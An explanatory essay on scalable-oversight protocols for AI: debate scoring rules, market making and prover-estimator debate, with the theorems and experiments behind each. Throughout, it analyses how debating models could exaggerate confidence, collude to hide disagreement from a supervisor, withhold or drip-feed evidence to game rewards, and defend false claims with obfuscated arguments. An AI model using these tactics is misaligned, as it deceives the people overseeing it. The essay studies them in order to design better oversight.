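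Language models often make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, while correlations among human forecasters are typically 0.1–0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable because forecasters all get surprising events wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer, and that more accurate models shared more of their errors. Debates between more accurate models might therefore leave more mistakes unchallenged.

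Using a different model as the opponent could help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote among 15 models was less accurate than the best single model. But on 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right. There was usually a model that would have made a useful opponent, but a supervisor would have had to pick it without knowing the answer.

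Copies of one model are especially likely to agree. If their reports differ by 4 points through random variation, the gain from arguing is only 0.08, and which copy benefits from defending the claim is random. The copies can still learn to forecast, because the more accurate report scores higher, but they get little training in how to argue.

Relative scoring can also discourage debaters from sharing information. Suppose the supervisor scores final reports against a known answer. A has evidence that makes a claim 90% likely, and B would report 60% without it. If A withholds the evidence, A's expected relative score is 0.09. If A explains the evidence and B moves to 90%, it falls to 0. If A misleads B into reporting 30%, it rises to 0.36, and the judge hears the same misleading argument. If the debaters were scored separately, informing B would not lower A's score.

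This changes if the debaters submit sealed reports before the speeches and the reports are scored against the verdict. If A has reported 0.9 and B 0.6, A gains 0.06 on average for every 10 percentage points it adds to the chance of acceptance, so it has a reason to present its evidence. But A still benefits from hiding that evidence from B until both have reported.

### Rewarding only the closer forecast

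Giving the whole reward to the debater with the closer forecast can favor an overconfident debater. In the example where A reports 0.7 and B reports 0.9, B would win whenever the judge accepted the claim, which happens 70% of the time, even though A's report is exactly right.

This contest rewards exaggeration. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) considers two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reported a number above 90%, she would win if the event happened, which she thinks has an 80% chance. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) also found that a forecaster who wants to beat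 a rival should typically report more extreme probabilities. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest that picks its winner without using chance cannot always make honesty strictly best. They propose a lottery between two forecasters in which the one with the better Brier score has a 50% chance of winning plus half the difference between their scores. In the running example, A would win 52% of the time. Under mild conditions, no other truthful contest between two forecasters on a single event favours the more accurate one more strongly. AI training can reward the difference in scores directly, so it needs no lottery. The incentive problem returns if a developer uses a forecasting contest to decide which of two models to keep.

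Adding up scores over many debates may not help either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a long series of coins that are either all biased towards heads or all biased towards tails, with equal probability. A forecaster that says 50% for every coin is calibrated, but whichever way the coins are biased, a forecaster that guessed that direction will probably beat it. A judge who might be lenient or strict would make verdicts correlated across debates in the same way.

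Dividing a fixed reward between the debaters can also lead them to exaggerate. Kovařík and Carey mention sharing it in inverse proportion to the distance between each debater's stated probability and the judge's final belief. Suppose the judge picks a side, and a debater believes it has a 70% chance of winning while its opponent puts that chance at 50%. The debater can expect 56% of the reward if it reports 70%, and 80% if it claims certainty.

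Training algorithms can accidentally turn relative scoring into a contest where only winning counts. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that GRPO divides differences in reward by their spread, which leaves only the sign of the difference in a group of two samples. If two debaters were scored as such a group, a narrow victory would count as much as a large one. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that dividing by the spread makes models overconfident about uncertain outcomes, and that models trained without this step were well calibrated.

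### Collusion

Separate scores also let forecasters gain by coordinating their reports. If A and B both report 0.8 instead of 0.7 and 0.9, their combined Brier penalty falls by 0.02 whether the judge accepts the claim (from 0.10 to 0.08) or rejects it (from 1.30 to 1.28). *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) credits Chun and Shachter with showing that such an opportunity exists under every strictly proper scoring rule whenever forecasters disagree. Coordinating in this way also hides the disagreement from the supervisor.

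A would need a reason to join this scheme, because if the true chance of acceptance is 0.7, A's expected penalty rises from 0.21 to 0.22 while B's falls from 0.25 to 0.22. Human forecasters could split the gain, but debaters usually cannot transfer reward. Two copies of the same debater would still both benefit on average if they swapped roles across many debates.

Relative scoring removes the joint gain when there are two debaters, because their rewards always add up to zero. If a third debater is added, any two can still gain at the third's expense. For example, suppose each debater's reward is its own score minus the average of the other two scores. If two debaters change their stated confidences from 0.7 and 0.9 to 0.8 each, their combined reward rises by 0.01 whatever the verdict.

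Neyman and Roughgarden solve this with a modified Brier rule. For m forecasters, it subtracts (m − 1)² times the score that the others' average report would have earned, then adds a term based on the probability the others gave to what happened. A group's total reward then depends only on its average report, and changing that average lowers the total under at least one outcome. An earlier method, from *Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020), works only if reports stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. Neyman and Roughgarden note that it either requires very large payments or gives almost no incentive for accuracy over most of the permitted range.

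These defences address debaters that coordinate their reports, but not debaters that coordinate to withhold arguments. Two debaters that forecast the verdict equally well each receive 0, whether they both argue hard or both barely argue. Kovařík and Carey suggest a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but warn that this may be harder to judge than the original question. A reward for winning gives each debater a reason to argue, since either one could gain by making its case.

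## Giving one model the probabilities and the other the attack

Relative scoring gives two equally good forecasters little reason to argue. A designer can avoid this by having one model state probabilities without arguing for either side, and rewarding the other for showing that those probabilities are wrong.

### Market making

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes training two models, a predictor and an adversary, with a single human judge. Given a yes-or-no question, the predictor estimates the probability that the judge will finally assign to "yes". The adversary then writes an argument that tries to move that prediction as far as possible, and the predictor reads it and predicts again. They repeat this until the predictions settle or they reach a set number of rounds. The judge then reads all the arguments and gives a final probability. The predictor is scored on how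 close each prediction was to that probability, and the adversary is scored on how far each argument moved the next prediction. After training, the developer keeps the predictor and discards the adversary.

The name comes from an analogy with prediction markets. Suppose a share that pays $1 if an event happens costs 50 cents, and a trader can do something that raises the event's probability to 80%. The trader expects 80 cents back for every 50 cents spent. The price is stable only when no trader can profit this way, so a stable price already reflects anything traders could do to change the event's probability. In Hubinger's version, the traders' actions are arguments and the predictor sets the price. At the hoped-for equilibrium, the predictor can state, before any arguments are presented, what the judge would believe after hearing all the relevant ones. Hubinger argues that this comes closer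 to a person's considered opinion than debate does, because debate presents only the two most convincing positions.

The predictor has no case to argue, so it cannot improve its score by arguing badly. But it still forecasts the judge instead of the truth, and it can influence what it forecasts because the adversary chooses its arguments in response to the predictions. A predictor that planned ahead might choose predictions that make the judge easier to predict. Hubinger therefore wants both models to be myopic, so that each optimizes only its reward for the current step.

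An adversary that plans ahead can earn more reward by releasing its evidence gradually. Suppose the predictor is at 50% and the adversary has evidence that settles the question. Presenting it all at once moves the prediction by 50 points, for a reward of 0.5. The adversary might instead release it in pieces, each equally likely to move a well-calibrated predictor up or down by 5 points. On average, the prediction then takes 100 pieces to reach 0% or 100%, for a total reward of 5.0.

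Rohin Shah raised a more basic objection in the comments on *AI safety via market making*. Market making requires the judge to reach the right answer from the arguments without trusting whoever supplied them, whereas a debate judge only has to recognise the better of two arguments. For example, the earlier judge, who can add only two numbers at a time, might have to find the total of 1,024 numbers. Debaters can halve the disputed part of the list about ten times until they reach a sum the judge can check. In market making, the judge has no reason to believe an adversary that announces the total of half the list, so the adversary would have to walk the judge through 1,023 additions.

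If the judge runs out of time before then, a good predictor will predict the estimate the judge makes from incomplete evidence. Suppose 80 of 100 coins show heads, the adversary reveals ten of them at random, and the judge counts each hidden coin as half a head. The judge's estimate will average 8 + 45 = 53, so the predictor should predict 53 even if it can see every coin.

One possible fix is to let the adversary quote the predictor's own answers to smaller questions, such as the totals of the two halves of the list. If the predictor is reliable on short lists, the judge can use those answers to check longer ones. This works for adding up a list because every list can be split into shorter ones. In other problems, the justifications may be circular. The adversary could defend "8 − 5 = 2" by quoting the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, then defend "2 + 5 = 8" by quoting its answer that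 8 − 5 = 2. There may also be no stable prediction if the adversary can always change the judge's mind, even when the judge is right.

### Market making with language models

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version with 16 models from three families. One copy of a model acted as the market maker, giving an answer, its reasoning and a probability. A second copy, the trader, wrote an argument meant to shift that probability as far as possible. The exchange ended after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of one another. The table shows each family's average gain in accuracy from the first judgment to the last, in percentage points.

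| Models | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3 (7 models) | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3 (4 models) | 5.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.9 |

(The paper gives −1.0 for the GPT models on justice, which matches the average without GPT-4.1 nano. Including that model gives −0.3.)

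Results varied widely around the averages, and accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and dataset. Llama 70B gained 17 points on TruthfulQA, while the other three Llama models ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.6. Medium-sized Qwen models benefited most, with gains of 18 to 20 points on justice for the 4B, 8B and 14B versions. Gho and colleagues suggest that such models can use the trader's arguments but are still uncertain enough to need them. They also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, although debate sometimes produced the larger gain over its own starting point.

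We can learn little about Hubinger's incentives from these results, because nobody trained or rewarded the models. The market maker also had no separate judge to predict, since its own last judgment counted as the result. The experiment tested whether a model answers better after reading arguments against its first answer. It is hard to know how much the trader contributed without a comparison in which the model reconsiders on its own. The stopping rule was also loose enough to count successive probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60 as an equilibrium, even though the answer changed from no to yes.

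### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Debates about long arguments are usually recursive. One debater splits its claim into subclaims, the other picks one it thinks is false, and they debate that subclaim next. They repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check.

An obfuscated argument defeats this procedure. Its conclusion is false, so it must contain an error, but neither debater can locate the error. Suppose x is the product of two large primes and a debater claims that x is prime. The debater divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor of x. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows x is not prime, so both know that at least one of the claims about the intervals is false. The honest debater would have to locate a factor of x to find out which one, and no known practical method can do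 that for a large enough x.

Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020 after experiments where people debated physics questions. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that an equally expert opponent could not find. The honest debater could only insist there was a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater can say just as easily about a long, correct argument.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the opponent an easier job. The prover makes the argument, and its opponent, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, without having to find the error. The prover then has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong.

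### The rounds of the debate

The debate has d levels of decomposition, with q subclaims at each level.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states the probability that the answer is yes. A program draws yes or no with that probability and makes a small payment to the prover if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover bets that the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It also splits the claim into q subclaims, using an agreed rule for how their truth decides the truth of the claim.
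3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim in turn, taking account of how the earlier ones came out. The program draws an outcome for each and applies the rule. The result shows whether the claim would be true according to the estimator's own numbers.
4. The program settles the bet by comparing this result with the probability that the estimator gave the claim earlier.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the process repeats.
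6. At the bottom, the judge answers the remaining claim directly, which settles the last bet.

Write p for the estimator's probability, y for the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false) and b for the bet, which is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". At level k the prover receives

rᵏ × b × (y − p)

and the estimator receives the same amount with the opposite sign. The number r is below 1, so bets are worth more as the debate approaches the judge. The initial payment is rᵈ⁺¹, the smallest of all.

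The judge evaluates only one claim. The earlier bets test whether the estimator's probabilities at one level are consistent with its probabilities at the level above. If the estimator gives a claim 90% but its subclaim probabilities imply only 40%, it loses to a prover that bets "too high".

### Why a linear bet can reward the true probability

The payment is linear in p, so it is not a proper scoring rule. If the prover always bet "too low", the estimator would receive p − y and do best by reporting 100%. The table shows the estimator's expected payment, without the factor rᵏ, for a claim that is true with probability 0.7.

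| Estimator's report | Prover always bets "too low" | Prover always bets "too high" | Prover knows the probability is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The prover sees the estimator's reported probability p before it bets. If the prover knows the true probability t, it bets in the profitable direction and the estimator loses |t − p| on average. The estimator can avoid an expected loss only by reporting t, which makes its average payoff zero whichever way the prover bets.

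The estimator can sometimes expect a higher payment from a report other than the safest one. Suppose it correctly believes 0.7 and knows that the prover believes 0.5. If it reports 0.7, it expects 0. If it reports 0.51, the prover bets "too high", and the estimator expects to gain 0.19. Against a prover that bets at random, every report has an expected payment of zero, so the estimator has no reason to be accurate. The incentive for honesty therefore depends entirely on the prover's skill, whereas under the Brier score it holds whatever the opponent believes.

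Against a skilled opponent, the bet penalizes small errors much more than the Brier score does. A model that misreports its probability by 2 percentage points loses 0.02 under the bet, compared with 0.0004 under the Brier score. As with relative scoring, the two models cannot gain by colluding, because their payoffs add up to zero.

### An obfuscated argument with 20 subclaims

Suppose the prover defends a false claim by splitting it into 20 subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Nineteen are true, and neither model has any information about which one is false.

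The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each of the 20 subclaims 95%. If it treated the subclaims as independent, they would all come out true 36% of the time, which would contradict the 0 it gave the main claim. So it chooses conditional probabilities that make exactly one subclaim false. It gives the first subclaim 19/20. If that comes out true, it gives the second 18/19, and so on, until the last subclaim would get 0 if all the others had come out true. Once one subclaim has come out false, it gives the rest 100%. The main claim is now false in every draw, as the estimator predicted, and a bet on it earns the prover nothing.

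The prover must then choose a subclaim. If it picks one at random and bets that 95% is too low, it gains 0.05 with probability 0.95 and loses 0.95 with probability 0.05, so its average gain is 0. If it splits that subclaim into 20 more in the same way, the estimator's doubt about each falls to 1 in 400. The prover's average gain is still 0, even though nobody can refute its argument.

A prover that knew where the error was could pick the false subclaim, bet "too high" and gain 0.95, so the defence works only if the estimator knows roughly what the prover knows. Irving acknowledges this in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and suggests using similar models and letting the estimator see the prover's context or thoughts. He expects the guarantee to fail if the prover is much stronger.

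The same defence works against honest provers. Suppose all 20 subclaims are true and the estimator gives the same numbers. It is wrong by 100 points about the main claim but by only 5 points about each subclaim, so an honest prover can win just 0.05 at the next level.

### Stability and the corrected definition

Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this by restricting honest provers to stable arguments, in which small errors about the subclaims cannot cause a large error about the claim. The July 2026 revision measures stability with a number ρ. If the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims are each within e of the truth, the probability they imply for the claim is within ρe of the truth.

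An argument whose q subclaims must all be true has ρ = q, so the example above has ρ = 20. A majority vote can have a much better (lower) ρ. Suppose a claim holds if most of 99 published papers support it, and 66 of them do. Overturning the majority would take 17 errors among those 66, which gives ρ = 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 papers supported the claim, one error would overturn the majority and ρ would be 50.

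The earlier definition missed errors that occur together, because it considered only estimators whose probability for each subclaim stayed close to the truth regardless of how earlier subclaims had come out. Suppose a claim depends on the majority of three subclaims, all of them true. If the estimator gives each an independent 10% chance of being false, the majority comes out false only 2.8% of the time. Errors seem to shrink from the subclaims to the main claim, and the original version required them to. Brown-Cohen and Irving gave the example of an argument in which 90% confidence in each subclaim supports 95% confidence in the main claim.

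But the estimator can give each of the three possible pairs a 5% chance of being false together. Each subclaim belongs to two pairs, so its chance of being false is still 10%, while a majority of the subclaims is false 15% of the time. If the first subclaim is false, the estimator gives the second only a 50% chance of being true, which the old definition would have ruled out. But the first subclaim is false in only one draw in ten, so the prover gains little from betting on that case. The revised definition uses each subclaim's overall probability instead, which makes ρ 1.5 for this argument. Once errors can occur together, ρ is at least 1 for any claim that the subclaims could overturn, so a good argument can keep errors from growing fast but can't shrink them.

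### What the theorems guarantee

The revised proof sets r to 1/ρ. By the completeness result, an honest prover that can answer every subclaim correctly and has a stable argument gets an expected payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does.

The three-subclaim example shows why. It has one level of decomposition, so r = 2/3 and the initial payment is r² = 0.444. If the estimator reports the true probabilities, the prover receives that payment and nothing more. If the estimator instead gives the claim 85% and each subclaim 90%, the initial payment averages 0.378. The consistency check adds nothing, because the numbers are consistent. The prover then bets that 90% is too low, the judge confirms the subclaim, and the prover gains 0.1. Its total is 0.478, so the estimator ends up 0.033 worse off than if it had reported the true probabilities. An estimator that gives a false probability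 for the top claim has to return to the truth somewhere, and the later bets are large enough to outweigh what it gained earlier.

The soundness result covers dishonest provers. For every prover strategy, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average payoff to

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η can be as small as the designer likes, at the price of more computation. This holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable or obfuscated. Suppose that suitable arguments exist for all but a small share of questions and training gets close enough to equilibrium. The proof then bounds the prover's errors at five times a small tolerance, so a tolerance of 1% means wrong answers on less than 5% of questions.

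The estimator in the proof produces probabilities that the prover cannot distinguish from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct it by gradient descent, repeatedly finding a way the prover could spot a difference and adjusting the probabilities to remove it. Each step needs the true answers, so nobody could run this procedure. The construction shows that a suitable estimator exists and puts an upper limit on how large it needs to be, but ordinary training would have to find one by other means.

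The limit is also high. It grows at least fourfold with each extra subclaim, because the estimator needs a probability for every combination of answers. It also grows with 1/η², and η has to be small compared with the payoff for honesty. With ρ = 4, three levels and a tolerance of 1%, the factor 1/η² alone is about 650 million. A trained network might need far less, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

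The training signal may also be weak. In the same example, a prover that is always correct is guaranteed a payoff of 1/256, or 0.0039, while one that is right 60% of the time gets at most 0.0023 plus η. Ignoring η, the difference is 0.0016, in a game where the last bet alone can win or lose almost 1. For an argument whose 20 subclaims must all be true, the guaranteed payoff would fall to 1/160,000.

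The result also depends on the order of play. The estimator's strategy may depend on the prover's, so the prover must in effect commit first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times per prover update, so that the prover always trains against an estimator that has adapted to its current strategy.

### Where stable arguments come from

A prover can make an argument more stable by replacing each judgment with a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence. In code review, for example, it could supply many tests, so that the case for the code holds even if any one of them is in doubt.

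The protocol cannot check whether the evidence is independent, so twenty articles that repeat one press release look like twenty sources. Stability normally affects only usefulness, since the soundness result doesn't need it. But if a designer relies on voting to provide stability, correlated evidence can make the wrong answer win the vote, and the debate would then reward the prover for defending that answer.

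In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it solved the examples that had motivated it. She had asked for a way to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and this protocol can be safe by rejecting both. She still hopes that obfuscation turns out to be rare in practice, or that a new protocol can recognise when debaters would know where to look for a flaw. A mathematician, for instance, can often quickly sense which lemma is suspicious, even if writing out the full reason would take pages.

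Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what happens if the judge has a systematic bias, such as rating gloomy claims as improbable. The estimator could predict the biased answers, as a debater scored on the judge's verdict would. But those answers may be inconsistent with one another, and the prover could then win by showing either that the estimator disagrees with the judge or that it contradicts itself. Irving replied that such a bias is a problem even before any debate begins, because a judge who checked every branch of the argument would still get the wrong answer.

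### Replacing the probabilities with a sensitivity check

A newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), keeps the stability condition but drops the stated confidence. The first debater splits its claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. The second debater calculates ρ from those answers. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the first debater loses immediately. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, weighted towards those that matter most to the result, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

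In the example of the 99 papers, a debater that falsely claims a majority by listing 66 supporting papers must be wrong about at least 17 of them, so checking one at random exposes the lie more than a quarter of the time. In general, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ at each level and 1/ρᵈ over d levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions would catch a lie with 95% probability. Checking everything would require examining 99³ claims, almost a million.

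The second debater only has to understand how the subclaims fit together in the argument, not judge whether any of them is true. Honesty is also guaranteed to be each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues point out that prover-estimator debate guarantees soundness only on average over questions, and only for an estimator that adapts to the prover.

They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgment only by asking questions. Finding the flaw reliably takes a number of questions proportional to ρᵈ, even with an honest assistant who can see the whole argument. The proof assumes that the questions at the bottom are all different. The difficulty with long, delicate arguments therefore doesn't come from using probabilities, and a better reward for stated confidence would not remove it.

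### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou trained language models to play the two roles, using questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of several thousand words. The prover defended a proposed answer by splitting it into subclaims. The estimator, which could read the passage, gave each subclaim a probability. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for the human judge, using a majority vote over repeated checks.

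The estimator was trained on the Brier score instead of the linear bet. The Brier score rewards accuracy even against a weak prover, but it requires a label for every subclaim scored, whereas the original protocol needs the judge's answer on only one claim per debate. The prover earned reward for finding subclaims on which the estimator was wrong and for reaching correct final answers. Training updated the estimator at every iteration and the prover at every fifth.

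Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. With Llama models of one billion parameters, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no upward trend, and its Brier score fluctuated throughout. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far it had moved from the original model stayed almost flat. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, with noisy Brier scores and prover rewards near zero. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level.

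Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between incentives and optimisation, in which gradient-based training may be unable to find the strategy that is best in theory. They call the failures structural rather than a result of scale. The general point is reasonable, particularly since the soundness proof relies on an estimator that nobody knows how to train, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

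The estimator's incentive was sound. The Brier score had greatly improved calibration when Damani and colleagues used it to train a 7B model that answered questions alone. But their questions had clear answers, whereas this estimator had to judge incoherent subclaims about long passages. This suggests that the estimator failed to learn more because of the data and the models than because of the game.

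The payoff is even less likely to explain the prover's failure. Against an estimator that assigns 50% to everything, a prover that recognised a true subclaim could bet "too low" under the original bet and gain 0.5 every time. A prover that cannot exploit this probably cannot identify which of its subclaims are true, or receives a reward too noisy to learn from. The prover was also updated at most about 20 times, once every five iterations over at most 100 iterations. A penalty for moving away from the original model further limited how much it could learn.

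Wrong labels would weaken both signals. If the stand-in judge mislabelled 20% of claims at random, even an estimator that knew every true answer could not average better than −0.16 on the Brier score, and the prover's gain in the example would fall from 0.5 to 0.3. Repeated votes help only if the judge's mistakes differ from one check to the next. Guan and Hou found the rewards only weakly related to correctness. For future work, they recommend first making the labels reliable, then collecting coherent decompositions and training the estimator on those before it faces a prover that is also learning.

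Their debates were also shallow, and they did not construct arguments with hidden flaws. The experiment shows that small models can fail at the basic task of splitting up claims and estimating their probabilities. It does not show whether models that can do both would resist obfuscated arguments, the problem Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the protocol to address.
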